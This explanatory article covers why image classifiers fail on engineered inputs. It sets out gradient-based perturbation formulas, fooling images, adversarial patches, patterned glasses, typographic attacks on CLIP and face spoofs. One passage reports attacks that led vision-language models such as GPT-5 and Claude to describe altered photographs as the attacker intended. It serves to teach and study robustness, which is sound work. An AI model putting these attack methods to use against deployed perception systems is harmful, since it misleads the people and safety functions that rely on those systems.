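# Why learned image classifiers fail on inputs engineered to look like a class

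## How an image classifier learns to sort pictures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "container ship", along with a confidence in that label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using labelled examples. They do very well on standard tests. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that they match or outperform people on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

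The same kind of program can also make mistakes that no person would. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network from Google, had labelled correctly. The pattern changed each value in the picture by .007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. To a person the two pictures look the same. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists by Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) that reprints the pair.

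The altered panda is an engineered input, an image or object that someone deliberately makes so that a classifier assigns it to a chosen or wrong class. Some other engineered inputs show no recognisable object, and some are printed faces or masks held up to a camera. To understand why a program that sorts unseen photographs accurately misclassifies such inputs, one has to know what the program computes and how its developers measured its accuracy.

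### From pixels to feature space

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel of a colour picture holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from a Stanford course, gives the example of a photograph 800 pixels by 600, which holds 1,440,000 numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used practice collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels and hold 3,072 numbers each. Written in one long row, those numbers form a vector, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. Every possible picture of that size has its own point, and changing the picture slightly moves the point slightly.

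Pixel values are a poor guide to what a picture shows. Moving the camera can change every pixel value even though the picture still shows the same cat. A network therefore passes the picture through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another.

A layer consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. In a convolutional network, the design that came to dominate image recognition after 2012, each unit covers only a small patch, typically three values by three, and the network slides the same set of weights across the whole picture. One set gives a large result wherever there is a horizontal edge and another wherever there is a vertical one, so each set produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Pooling layers then keep only the largest value in each small block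 of the map, which makes the pattern's exact position matter less.

Later layers do the same to the maps from earlier layers, and the patterns grow more complex. *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2021) describes early filters that respond to oriented edges and blobs of colour, and deep ones that respond to faces or to the figures of people and animals. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner regards this as a form of abstraction, in which each stage recodes the picture in a format more tolerant of "nuisance variation", the differences in position, pose or lighting that have no bearing on the class. Transformers, the other main design today, connect their layers differently but also end in a list of learned values.

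A feature is a property of the image that the network computes and uses for its decision. In feature space, each image is a point whose coordinates are the values of its learned features. Nobody picks these features by hand, and they need not correspond to single units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated one unit, then the images that lay furthest along a random direction in feature space. The images in each collection shared an evident theme, such as handwritten digits with a similar stroke, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its separate axes. This evidence is soft because it depends on people spotting themes, and people find common themes even in random lists of words, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties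 of Neural Networks", and two other papers*.

### From scores to confidence

The last layer is much simpler than the stack before it. For each class it holds one weight per feature and one constant. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products, and adds the constant:

score of class k = w_k · z + b_k

Here z is the image's vector of features, w_k is the vector of weights for class k, and b_k is the constant for that class. Li and colleagues calculate the scores for a toy classifier that has no earlier layers and takes four pixel values as input: 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog score is much higher, at 437.9.

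The weights for a class define a direction in feature space, and the class's score rises steadily as a point moves in that direction. The points where two classes score equally form a flat boundary. The earlier layers have to arrange the images so that flat boundaries can separate them. Battleday and colleagues describe the whole network as a learned transformation that supports the best linear separation between classes.

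A score can be any number, positive or negative. To get percentages, the network applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total is 11.107.

| Score | e to the power of the score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.389 | 66.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 24.5% |
| 0 | 1.000 | 9.0% |

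The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the percentages unchanged, but doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top class to 86.7%. Scores can keep growing as a point moves out along a class's direction, so confidence can approach 100% in parts of feature space far from any training image. Because the percentages must add up to 100, a classifier with no "none of these" class has to divide the full 100% among classes such as pandas, gibbons and container ships, even when the picture is television static. High confidence means that one score is well above the others. On ordinary photographs the top class is then often correct, but the formula doesn't guarantee this for other inputs.

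### Training by gradient descent

Before training, the weights are random, and so are the labels the classifier assigns. Training needs a measure of how bad the current weights are, called the loss. The usual loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct class is the one with 66.5% confidence, and 2.41 if it is the one with 9.0%. The loss for the whole training set is the average over its images.

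The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way,

w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The slopes are easiest to see at the output. For each wrong class, the slope of the loss with respect to the score equals the confidence in that class; for the correct class it equals the confidence minus one. If the correct class is the one with 9.0%, the slopes are 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910, so a step downhill lowers the two wrong scores and raises the right one. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these slopes back through the layers to every weight. The program then repeats the step on one small batch of images after another. Nothing in the procedure defines a panda. Weights change only because the change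 lowers the loss on the training images.

Goodfellow and colleagues made their gibbon by running the same calculation on the picture instead of the weights. They held the weights fixed, computed the slope of the loss with respect to each value in the photograph, and moved every value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raised the loss. The pattern of changes looks like noise, but nearly every one of the thousands of changes raises the loss.

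### Test accuracy and similarity

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new images, because a program could achieve it by storing the training images. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that copies the label of the closest stored picture, which is always perfect on its own training set. Developers therefore hold back some images for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Both sets come from the same training distribution, which means the source of the pictures and how often it yields each kind. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Careful developers adjust their settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end, to avoid fitting the network to the test.

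Test accuracy is good evidence of how well a network classifies new images from the same distribution as the test set. If a network scores 95% on 10,000 images it wasn't trained on, its true accuracy on that distribution is very likely within half a percentage point of 95%.

The network labels new photographs by a kind of similarity. A new photograph of a panda lands near the training pandas in feature space, and points close together get nearly equal scores, so it gets the same label unless a boundary runs between them. The network's layers determine which pictures count as similar. Many different arrangements of feature space would fit the training images equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the data.

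Pictures that look alike to a person do not always lie close together in feature space. The panda and its copy look identical and are almost the same point in pixel space, yet their feature vectors fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues note that computer-vision researchers commonly assumed otherwise and used the distance between network features to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. Szegedy and colleagues had already stated the assumption in its weakest form, that every picture within some very small distance of a training image should get the correct label with high probability. It failed on all the networks they studied. For each sample they tried, they found a picture that was hard to tell from the original but that the network misclassified.

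### Average case and worst case

How can a network pass its test and still have an error beside every picture? The test measures an average. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, and y for the correct label. Then:

- Average accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y when x comes from the training distribution.
- Worst-case accuracy is the probability that f(x + d) = y for every change d up to some fixed size.

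Worst-case accuracy counts an image as misclassified if even one change to it causes an error, no matter how many other changes are harmless. Average accuracy can therefore be close to 100% while worst-case accuracy is zero.

Szegedy and colleagues compared random and computed changes to pictures on a small network for handwritten digits, which made 1.64% errors on its test set. When they added random noise to the training digits with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network made no errors. At 0.3 it got 5% wrong. Changes computed for this network had an average size of only 0.058, and it got every digit wrong. So the size of the change matters much less than its direction, and in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions a random direction is very unlikely to be a harmful one. They describe the pictures that fool the network as low-probability "pockets", so a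 test set, which is a random sample, will almost never contain one.

When Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group in 2014, Martin Azizyan pointed out that, in the extreme case, a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of images without any change in its average error. Fractions are dense on the number line in this sense, since there is one as close as you like to any point, yet a number drawn at random has probability zero of being a fraction. Shalizi suggested that training images leave large gaps around every point and that training does not reward smooth behaviour inside the gaps, so the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". This explains why errors can exist unnoticed, but not why they are so easy to find, or why, as Szegedy and colleagues also found, a picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained on different images.

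The gap between average and worst-case accuracy is large even for networks designed to close it. The main method is adversarial training, which alters photographs slightly at each training step so that the network mislabels them, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with the best ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the best ordinary classifier reaches 91.0% accuracy, while the most robust network reaches 78.80% on unaltered photographs and 62.12% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, while the most robust network reaches 93.6% on unaltered photographs and 75.28% under attacks of up to 8/255. Reznik and colleagues report similar results for Swin-L, one of the strongest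 robust ImageNet classifiers, with 79.7% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 62.3% under attack.

Even the networks' accuracy figures under attack may be too high. They come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, which counts a photograph as safe if none of the four finds a change that flips its label, even though a better search might find one.

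## Kinds of input built to pass for a class

The altered panda began as a photograph and still looks like one. Other engineered inputs look like television static, a bright sticker or a sheet of paper with a word on it. An explanation of why one kind fools a classifier may not apply to another.

| Kind | What the maker does | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | Changes a real photograph slightly | The original object |
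| Fooling image | Builds a picture out of noise or abstract patterns | No object |
| Patch or patterned glasses | Adds a conspicuous printed pattern to a scene or a face | The scene or face, plus the pattern |
| Written word | Puts text on or over an object | The object, plus the text |
| Spoof | Shows the camera a copy or imitation, such as a printed face or a mask | A copy or, if it is good enough, the person it imitates |

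Someone makes each of these inputs on purpose, for a classifier that has already finished training. Classifiers also often make ordinary errors, on images that nobody built to mislead them. For example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used a copy of AlexNet, an influential ImageNet network from 2012, that mislabelled 42.6% of ordinary test photographs.

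An engineered input is used after training and changes only the picture x, unlike poisoning, in which an attacker changes the classifier f by tampering with its training data. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction for face recognition, assuming an attacker who arrives after training and can alter only what the camera captures.

### How the gradient leads to a perturbed image

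Szegedy and colleagues started with a photograph x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

with every pixel of x + r inside the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network's confidence in l rises. They tried different values of c until the resulting picture got the label they wanted. For AlexNet, they altered randomly chosen photographs until the network labelled each one "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values.

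The search works because the loss changes smoothly as the pixels change, and backpropagation computes the slope for every pixel at once. Suppose the loss for the correct label rises at a rate of 0.3 as pixel A gets brighter and falls at a rate of 0.2 as pixel B gets brighter. Brightening A by 0.01 and darkening B by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.003 + 0.002 = 0.005. Changing two pixels has very little effect, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the small increases in loss add up.

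The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues used for the panda does this for all the pixels in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and ε for the size of the change. The symbol ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes, one per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. To aim for a particular wrong class t, one goes down the slope of the loss for t, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

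x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. A one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 97.6%.

A stronger search takes many small steps. After each step, it recomputes the slopes and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this method, called projected gradient descent, as their main tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. To test how much the result depends on the starting point, they ran the search from 100,000 random points within the permitted distance of each of five test images from two datasets.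 The searches ended at many different pictures, but the final losses for any one image were nearly the same, and none was much higher than the rest. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit further and further along the direction given by their formula. Once the change was large enough, the classifier kept mislabeling it over a long, unbroken range. This also complicates the idea that images that fool a classifier occupy only tiny, isolated regions among all possible images.

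### Adversarial training as a formula

If a program can find harmful changes, a training procedure can include them. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with two parts, one inside the other:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ in S can cause on one image. Training seeks the weights that minimize the average of this worst loss, where E is the average over the training distribution. Ordinary training also minimizes the average loss, but on unaltered images. Since nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, developers use the best change that a gradient search finds.

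Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simpler version, which gave equal weight to the original image and its one-step altered copy. The deeper network's error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error, which was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and concluded that secure networks were "within reach". The current RobustBench record is 75.28%, a large improvement, but a network with that accuracy is still far from secure.

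The formula covers only changes in S. A network could have a small worst-case loss over all changes of up to ε per pixel and still fail on a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot, or on a picture that was never a photograph.

### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues made pictures of this last kind, mainly with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The program starts with random pictures and stores, for each class, the one that has received the network's highest confidence for that class so far. It then picks a stored picture, changes it at random, and runs the network on the result. The new picture replaces the stored one for any class in which it gets higher confidence.

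They stored the pictures in two ways. In the direct version, every pixel could change independently, which gives static. In the indirect version, a small formula turned each pixel's position into a colour, which gives symmetrical and repeating patterns. The indirect version can also draw recognisable things. People had used it on a website called Picbreeder to breed pictures that both they and AlexNet could name.

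On handwritten digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with pictures that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the static pictures reached a median confidence of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, though for 45 classes the program found pictures with at least 99% confidence. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. A third method, which followed the gradient upwards for a chosen class, also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures with 99.99% confidence.

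Many of the patterns contain features of the class that a viewer can recognize once they know the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the other 999, not a whole object. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized parts of objects more than the objects' overall structure.

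Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the evolutionary search was unnecessary, at least for small pictures. They fed 1,000 samples of random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, and it assigned 93.4% of them to some class with over 50% confidence. It labelled about half of these samples as frogs and none as airplanes. One gradient step from a noise sample towards a chosen class made the network assign that class 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. A radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with distance from stored reference points, made no such errors on noise in a similar test with digits, but classifiers of this kind generalise poorly to new pictures.

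One remedy is to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this, it worked much better on ImageNet than on digits. On digits, they repeated the cycle for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still produced new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

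The retrained ImageNet network may have succeeded mainly by learning to recognise the generator's style. When the researchers gave it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the new class. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network to reject every sample of pure noise. Noise with one gradient step added still fooled it.

### Patches, glasses and written words

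Perturbed images usually have to reach the classifier as exact files because their changes are so faint. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed the change to be visible. They photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a small printed sticker on the table, the network labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

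To design the sticker, they used the gradient to raise the average confidence in "toaster" over many photographs, with the patch at random positions, sizes and angles:

p̂ = arg max over p of E [ log Pr(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

An adversarial patch is an image made to be pasted into a photograph so that a classifier reports a chosen class, such as "toaster". Its makers optimize its average effect over many photographs, locations, rotations and sizes, so it works in scenes they have never seen, whereas a perturbed image works only for the photograph it started from. The toaster patch was also better than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size at making the classifier report "toaster", so it does more than add a toaster to the scene.

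Brown and colleagues attribute this to how people label training photographs. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. They expected a program that labels every object separately to call the patch a toaster without changing its label for the banana, but they didn't test this. If they are right, part of the failure comes from giving each photograph only one label.

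Sharif and colleagues trained face-recognition networks on celebrities and members of their own laboratory, then printed eyeglass frames with patterns computed to make the networks misidentify the wearer. Three of the researchers wore the frames, and all three avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Passing for a specific person was less reliable. One of the three, a white man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. The researchers knew the networks' weights, and the networks were trained to recognize only 10 and 143 people, so these rates don't carry over to a large commercial system.

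Adding a word to a picture can also make a classifier mislabel it, without any computation by the attacker. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text and classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of possible labels. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat. The model gave "iPod" 95.5% confidence and "meerkat" 0.2%. Putting dollar signs on a picture of a dog changed its label to "piggy bank". OpenAI's summary of the work traces this error to a single unit that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Handwritten words on a piece of paper often cause mislabeling too.

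Unlike the pattern on a patch, which means nothing to a person, the word "iPod" means the same to a person as it does in CLIP's training data. A person reads the word and still says that the animal is a meerkat. CLIP had to divide 100% among labels such as "iPod", "weasel" and "meerkat", none of which describes a meerkat with writing on it. The feature behind the error is useful because text in ordinary pictures often names the thing shown.

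### Spoofs and the case of the printed face

People try to fool face recognition systems by holding a printed photograph or a tablet up to the camera, or by wearing a mask, either to pass for another person or to avoid recognition. Standards bodies call this a presentation attack. Many systems run a second classifier beside the one that identifies faces, with two classes, "real person" and "attack".

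The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 such detectors from 45 developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the results on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST set each detector so that it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine images, and counted the attacks it missed. The table gives the lowest miss rate on still images for six types of attack.

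| Type of spoof | Missed when the aim is to impersonate | Missed when the aim is to evade |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0.0% | 5% |
| Printed photograph or screen | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photograph or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |

NIST described only the types that several developers could detect well. The table makes the field look better than it is, because each cell shows the best detector for that type and no single detector was best for every type. The evasion figures come from only the 27 of 82 detectors that attempted that task. The test covered only software that works on finished images, not phones and gates that use depth sensors or infrared light or ask the person to turn their head.

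Spoofs don't fit neatly into the definition of an engineered input. Suppose a stranger holds up a good printed photograph of Anna at a door that opens for her, and the recognition program outputs "Anna". The output correctly identifies the face in the picture but not the person at the door. If the same program were sorting a family album, "Anna" would be the correct label for a photograph of that photograph.

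Whether a class is wrong depends on what the label is for. At the door, the label means that a person is in front of the camera, and the print is an engineered input because someone used it to get that label falsely. In the album, the label doesn't have that meaning, so the same picture given to the same program is not an engineered input.

The altered panda picture still contains enough information to identify a panda, since people can recognize one in it. But a perfect print of Anna's face could produce the same image, pixel for pixel, as the living Anna. A program that receives only that image must give the same answer in both cases, however good its training. To tell them apart, it needs other evidence, such as the edge of the paper, movement or depth.

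NIST's results fit this. Detectors easily caught printed photographs and screens when the frames and the attacker's hands were in view, but every detector made more errors when the picture was zoomed in to exclude them. Many detectors also did better on video than on a single still. A successful spoof can therefore show that appearance alone didn't give the detector enough information. It is weaker evidence of odd features inside the network than a successful attack with patterned glasses, because the camera image still shows who is wearing the glasses.

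### Transfer between networks

The gradient search uses the weights of one network. If its results depended on how that network happened to be trained, another network should label the altered pictures correctly. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They altered test digits to fool a network trained on the first half, then showed them to a network of the same design trained on the second.

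When the researchers altered the digits just enough to fool the first network every time, the second network misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the pixel scale, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. Enlarged changes made to fool the second network gave the first an error rate of 27%. Transfer is therefore partial, but the enlarged changes still caused many times more errors than noise, even though the two networks had no training images in common.

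Separately trained networks often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested a simple one-layer classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Fooling images also transfer between networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and about 64% of the images evolved for one got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%. Evolving images to raise the average confidence of three different networks still produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

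The cause of these failures must therefore be something that separately trained networks share. The main candidates are features common to their training data and the way networks pack many features into one layer. Because these inputs transfer between networks, an attacker can build one on a network whose weights are public and try it on a network whose weights are secret.

### What still fools current systems

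These early experiments used small networks that are now old, but even the top-ranked classifiers on RobustBench mislabel many photographs altered to fool them.

Much of the recent research concerns vision-language models, which are given a picture and a question and reply in words. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe an altered photograph as the attacker intended. All three models describe a dog when shown an altered photograph of a panda, and elephants in their natural surroundings when shown one of a pizza. The attack does not need the models' weights. These examples show that such failures occur in recent commercial models, but not how often.

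*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) supplies some rates. The researchers altered photographs and their captions together, using an older open model called ALBEF, and asked other models whether each picture matched its caption. On smaller commercial models, an established attack succeeded this often:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.01% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.92% |
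| GPT-5 mini | 47.44% |

The newer generation did better, but attacks designed on ALBEF still succeeded against it a third to half of the time. Because the captions changed along with the pictures, these rates overstate the effect of changing the pictures alone. All four are small models from OpenAI, which has since released newer ones.

The recent evidence on vehicle cameras concerns distance rather than class labels. Many vehicles and robots judge depth with two cameras side by side, matching each point in one view to the same point in the other. Repeated patterns interfere with this matching, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than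 it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, so it does not come from learning alone.

A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. By the definition used here, the projected checkerboard is closely related to an engineered input and the fence causes an ordinary error, but the fault in the system is the same. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, therefore treats it as both a safety and a security problem, and her team changed how the systems estimate depth instead of just training them on more striped pictures.

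## Distance in pixels, in learned features and in perception

A person sees no difference between the panda and its altered copy, but a classifier puts them in different classes. Calling the classifier's measure of similarity wrong assumes that a correct one exists. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1970) argued that there isn't one until somebody fixes which properties matter. In his example, a bystander at an airport compares suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passenger by owner and destination. Goodman also imagined three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with a drop of red dye. The water and the acid look alike, but a thirsty person needs to group the water with the dyed water.

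Goodman objected that counting shared properties cannot show which things are more alike if belonging to any group, however odd, counts as a property, because every pair of things then shares the same number. For example, among pictures of the panda, its altered copy and a container ship, the panda and the copy share two groups, the pair of them and the set of all three. The panda and the ship also share two. In general, n things form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, and any two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

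Satosi Watanabe had proved a version of this in 1969 that starts from descriptions (Blumson, 2022, *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*). Suppose the basic descriptions are "white" and "swims", which gives four kinds of thing. Combining the two descriptions with "and", "or" and "not" produces 16 descriptions, each fitting a different set of kinds. A white swimmer shares four of these with a brown swimmer, and also four with a brown thing that cannot swim. Watanabe named the result after Andersen's ugly duckling, which by this count is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. His *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) grouped it with Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue". Quine (1969) made the related complaint that defining similarity by shared properties only moves the problem to deciding what counts as a property.

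Nobody believes the conclusion, so one of the assumptions must be false. Some philosophers reply that only a few descriptions pick out real properties. Blumson argues that well-known versions of this reply fail, including one that implies each thing has at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had also considered importance, but thought it changed too easily with context and interest to support a fixed measure.

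A trained classifier avoids this difficulty because training determines which properties count (its features) and how much each one counts (its weights). Similarity is therefore definite for that network, but a person looking at the same pictures may count other properties or weigh the same ones differently.

### Three distances

Pixel distance compares two pictures value by value. The usual version is the straight-line distance,

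distance(x, x′) = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

where xᵢ is the i-th value of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an all-black and an all-white picture are √150,528 ≈ 388 apart, which is the maximum. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on engineered inputs. A copy in which every value has moved by 0.007 is only 2.7 from its original. Limits such as 4/255 on RobustBench use a different pixel distance, the largest change to any single value.

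Feature distance applies the same formula to the feature vectors, so it depends on the network and on the layer.

Perceptual distance is how different two pictures look to a person, and no formula gives it. Psychologists estimate it by having people compare or match stimuli. Goodman accepted that if many such methods produce closely matching maps of similarity, the maps can serve as a standard measure. But they hold for laboratory conditions, and Goodman thought they create a measure of similarity more than reveal one.

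The three distances often disagree.

| Pair of pictures | Pixel distance | Feature space | To a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panda and its altered copy | Tiny | Opposite sides of a boundary | Identical |
| A cat and the same cat after the camera moves | Large | Usually the same side | Nearly the same |
| A photograph and a copy with heavy random noise | Large | Usually the same side | Clearly different |
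| A starfish and a fooling image labelled "starfish" | Large | The same side | Unrelated |

People, too, respond more to the direction of a change than to its size. In an experiment described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to choose changes to photographs, up to a pixel distance of 30. These changes altered what people reported seeing when the pictures appeared for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no effect.

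Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, therefore define a perturbed image by two distances instead of one. Write f for the network's label, h for the person's label, and D for distance in the features that the person uses. Then x′ is a perturbed version of x that fools the network if

f(x) ≠ f(x′), h(x) = h(x′) and D(x, x′) < δ

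for some small δ. They prove that a single unnecessary feature can be enough to deprive a classifier of guaranteed robustness. Suppose a digit classifier uses the shape of the strokes and also the brightness of one corner, which people ignore. Changing the corner leaves D at zero, and may still carry the picture over a boundary. The theorem doesn't say how often this happens or how large the change must be, and it assumes a human judge who never makes a mistake.

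### How tiny changes add up

Consider a single score that a classifier computes directly from the pixels, as a weighted sum of all 150,528 values. Let the weights have an average size of m, some positive and some negative. An attacker may change each value by 0.007. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every value with a positive weight and darkens every value with a negative one. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

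0.007 × m × 150,528 ≈ 1,054m

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. A sum of n random steps typically grows only with the square root of n. If all the weights are of size m, the typical shift is

0.007 × m × √150,528 ≈ 2.7m

The two altered pictures are equally far from the original in pixel distance, but the attacker's changes shift the score 388 times as much as the random changes typically do. The chance that changes chosen by coin toss produce even a tenth of the attacker's shift is below one in 10³⁰⁰. Making the random changes larger can't make up the difference. To typically match the attacker's shift of 1,054m, they would have to change each value by about 2.7, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

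The calculation shows why the number of pixels matters, although whether 1,054m is enough to change the label depends on the gap between the top two scores. Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave this explanation, point out that the largest change to any one value stays the same as n grows, while the shift in the score can grow in proportion to n. They tested it on a model with no hidden layers that only tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every value by 0.25 in the worst direction. The signs of such a model's weights give the worst pattern, which to a person looks unrelated to 3s and 7s.

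The same arithmetic explains why tests with random noise miss the weakness. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and cats. A gradient search could fool the networks on about 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to a fixed multiple of the size of the successful attack, and counted the image if any of them fooled the network. Noise up to twice the size of the attack fooled it on 0.17% of the images, up to five times on 2.57%, and up to ten times on 40.57%, though noise that large can make the object hard for a person to recognize. On ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many values, noise ten times the size of the attack fooled the standard network ResNet50 on only 2.5% of vulnerable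 images.

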